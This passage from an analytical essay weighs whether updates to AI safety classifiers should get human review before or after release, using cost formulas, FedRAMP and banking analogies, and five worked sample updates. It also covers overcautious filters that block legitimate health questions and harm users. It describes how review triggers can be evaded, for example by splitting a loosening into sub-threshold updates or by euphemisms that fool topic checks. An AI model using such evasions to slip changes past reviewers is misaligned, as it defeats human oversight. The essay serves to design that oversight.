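FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, went further. Cloud companies used to need permission for significant changes to a certified service, but now they can notify their customers instead. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls the old requirement one of the largest incentives for building separate versions for government customers. None of these regulators has shown that safety stayed the same after it relaxed its rules, but their complaints about the old ones are consistent.

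A company can keep its list of triggers useful by recording how often each one leads to a refusal or a correction. If a trigger has sent 50 updates to reviewers and they found nothing wrong with any, its limit is probably too low. The exceptions are triggers for severe harm and for changes to the gate, where catching one bad update in several years could justify all the reviews.

### Reviewing an update after release

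An update can take effect before a person sees it. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) divides changes by when customers hear about them. Providers don't have to report routine changes, and FedRAMP's examples of these include new signatures for security software, which closely resemble classifier updates. Providers notify customers of larger changes that don't add significant new risks within ten business days after making them, and must give 30 business days' notice before changes that alter the service's risks. In an emergency, a provider may make any of these changes immediately, but must then supply all the paperwork and complete the assessment.

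The cost comparison shows when review after release is the better choice. Let $\ell$ be the harm that a bad version does per hour. A review that takes $T$ hours before release leaves the old gap open for that time, at a cost of $H \cdot T$. The same review after release closes the gap at once, but a bad version that the reviewer would have caught runs for $T$ hours, which costs $p \cdot c \cdot \ell \cdot T$ on average. The reviewer's time is the same in both cases and $T$ cancels out, so review before release is better only when

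$$p \cdot c \cdot \ell > H$$

If a bad version of the spam fix did its 500 units of harm over 50 hours, $\ell$ would be 10 and the left side 0.1, far below the 10 units of hourly harm from waiting. If a bad version of the biology filter did its 100,000 units over 500 hours, $\ell$ would be 200 and the left side 2, compared with an $H$ of 1. Review before release would still be better, but by 2 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 8. Most of the benefit would come from having somebody review the update within hours instead of never. However, the calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily. If attackers test a relaxed filter as soon as the company announces it, the first eight hours could be the worst.

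An urgent update meant to make a classifier stricter is a good candidate for immediate release, with human review within a day. But a retrained classifier usually also allows some of what the old version blocked. To prevent this, the company can keep the old version running until the review and block whatever either version blocks, which causes at most a day of extra false positives. The reviewer then decides whether the new version can replace the old one.

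The company also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews an update. An emergency rule could expire after three days unless someone confirms it, so that a hasty block on a whole subject doesn't become permanent because it was forgotten. Expiry suits a separate rule or a changed threshold, but it is awkward for retrained weights, because a later version may have learned from the same examples by then. It would also be a poor default for severe harms, since an attacker could wait for the fix to expire. In those cases, the update should stay in place and the company should alert someone more senior.

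Meta uses a waiting period for some automated changes. An approved change goes live after a set delay, and until then a person can reject it. This delays updates as much as waiting for a person's approval does, but a busy reviewer can't hold one up indefinitely. The weakness is that if nobody rejects a change, the company won't know whether anyone looked at it. For changes written by people, the same system sometimes lets the author release a change immediately and have it reviewed afterward, and it waives review for the safest changes.

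Updates that set off no trigger still need an occasional check, because otherwise the company won't learn what its triggers miss. It could pick a tenth of them at random for a full review, and should choose only after the engineers have finished, so that they can't take extra care with the updates that will be reviewed. Estimating $p$ this way takes a long time. If reviewers examine 20 updates in a year and find no fault, as many as 14% of such updates could still be bad, and more if the reviewers miss things. The reviews are more useful for finding kinds of fault that the triggers don't cover, since one example is enough to add a trigger.

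Finally, a person should do a full review whenever accumulated change reaches a set limit, because small losses add up even when each update passes. Suppose every update unblocks 0.3% of what the filter used to stop. None reaches the 1% trigger for loosening. If the company also compares each candidate with the last version that a person reviewed in full, and sets a limit of 2%, the seventh update in a row will go to a reviewer. The company must compare the two versions directly, because adding up the changes from each release would count a verdict twice if it changed and then changed back.

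### Five sample updates

The table applies the scheme to five updates, again under the assumptions that reviewers catch half of the bad updates and that approval adds eight hours. The chance of a fault is 2% for the first three updates and 10% for the last two, where outside data or a weaker gate makes a fault more likely.

| Update | Triggers | Loss prevented | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
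| Block a new spam campaign | None | 5 | 80 | Release automatically |
| Block a jailbreak that attackers are using to ask about biological weapons | Severe harm, slow labels | 20 | 4,000 | Release at once alongside the old version, review within a day |
| Let more health questions through the biological-weapons filter | Severe harm, loosening, new policy, slow labels | 1,000 | 8 | Specialist review before release |
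| Retrain the filter for insults on users' appeals | Loosening, outside data | 25 | 8 | Review before release |
| Lower a pass mark in the release gate | Change to the gate | 500 | 8 | Review before release |

The second and third updates concern the same dangerous subject but get opposite treatment. Attackers can use the jailbreak for every hour the fix waits, so the example sets $H$ at 500. The old filter keeps running beside the new one, so a bad version would mostly block harmless questions, and $L$ is only 2,000. A person should review updates on severe subjects, but that review doesn't always have to happen before the update is deployed.

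The decision is closer for the update to the insult filter. With the usual 2% chance of a fault, review would prevent 5 units of harm and cost 8, so the company would release the update automatically. It goes to a reviewer only because the filter is trained on appeals, which people who want to send insults can also file. If staff had checked every appeal before training, automatic release would be reasonable.

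Lowering a pass mark does no immediate harm, but weaker versions could then pass until someone raises the mark again. The $L$ of 10,000 for this change covers all of those versions.

### Tightening also hurts people

Releasing a tightening first and reviewing it later assumes that false positives are less harmful than false negatives, but they can be serious for the people they affect. Before Anthropic relaxed its biology filter, Fable 5 handed many questions about lab results and symptoms to a weaker model, and Constantin reports that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models says that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Some of them may have moved to models with weaker filters, in which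 case the extra caution didn't prevent the harm.

The bank rule is a poor guide on this point. A bank that overestimates its risk ties up its own money, although borrowers may eventually pay for that, while an AI company that blocks too much mostly harms its users. The company's list should therefore include updates that tighten a classifier past a set limit, such as doubling the false positive rate for any group of users. If attackers were already using the gap that an update closes, it could still go out immediately, but a reviewer would have to confirm it within a day. Microsoft's four faults between April 2025 and November 2026 all blocked legitimate mail or links, so a list that covered only loosening would not have sent any of them to a reviewer.

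### Splitting an update to avoid review

If an update goes to a person only when it unblocks at least 1% of requests, an engineer who wants to unblock 3% could avoid review by releasing four updates of 0.75% each. This can happen without bad intent, because small releases are good practice and engineers are tempted to trim the last change before a deadline. The European Commission forbids banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones, and tells them to choose the highest category when in doubt. The EBA would have banks add up similar changes to one rating system before comparing them with the thresholds. It would exempt work that takes more than a year if the bank gives its supervisor the plan.

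A safety classifier is easier to protect than a bank model because software can compare any two versions on the same requests. With the 2% limit on accumulated change, the engineer's third update would go to a reviewer however small it was. Splitting an update can still get past triggers that depend on how a change is described, such as whether a revised sentence in the rules counts as a new policy. That is a good reason to send any edit to the text to a person, who can quickly approve spelling corrections.

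The engineer may also wrongly decide that a trigger doesn't apply. Nuclear operators must record why each change they made under the rule didn't need approval, and send the regulator a summary at least every two years. FedRAMP requires providers to keep records of how they classified each change, and can require a provider to request approval in advance as part of a formal plan to correct earlier failings. An AI company could do the same internally, with someone outside the release team reading a sample of the explanations.

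### When nobody knows the chance of a fault

The formula looks least reliable when a threat is new, because there are no similar updates to estimate $p$ from, but the break-even values can still help. For the biology filter, review is worthwhile unless $p$ is below 0.016%, or one in 6,250. The company would need nearly 19,000 similar updates without a fault before it could be confident that $p$ is that low, so it can justify review without knowing $p$. For the spam fix, review is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 32%, and ten good updates in a row would be reasonable evidence that it is lower.

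The hard cases lie between these two, where a break-even value of perhaps 3% falls in the middle of the plausible range. A new threat usually makes waiting harmful too. Running both versions together is then the safest way to give a reviewer time to find out more, because it limits how badly the new version can do in the meantime.

### Triggers that fail to fire

Most of the triggers rely on measurements that can fail in the same ways as the classifier. Software that checks whether an update concerns chemical weapons may be fooled by talk of "food flavorings". A sample of ordinary traffic may contain no requests of the kind an update has unblocked. If the training data doesn't record where each example came from, the software may report that none came from outside.

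A missing or failed measurement should therefore send the update to a person, just as a missing verdict should block a dangerous request. The company can also test a trigger by planting updates that should set it off and checking whether they reach a reviewer. Some triggers need hardly any measurement. Software can detect with near certainty whether a rule, an exemption list or a pass mark has changed, provided the update pipeline can't write to those files. A company that doubts its other measurements should start with these triggers, and send every update for its most dangerous categories to a person until the other measurements have proved reliable.
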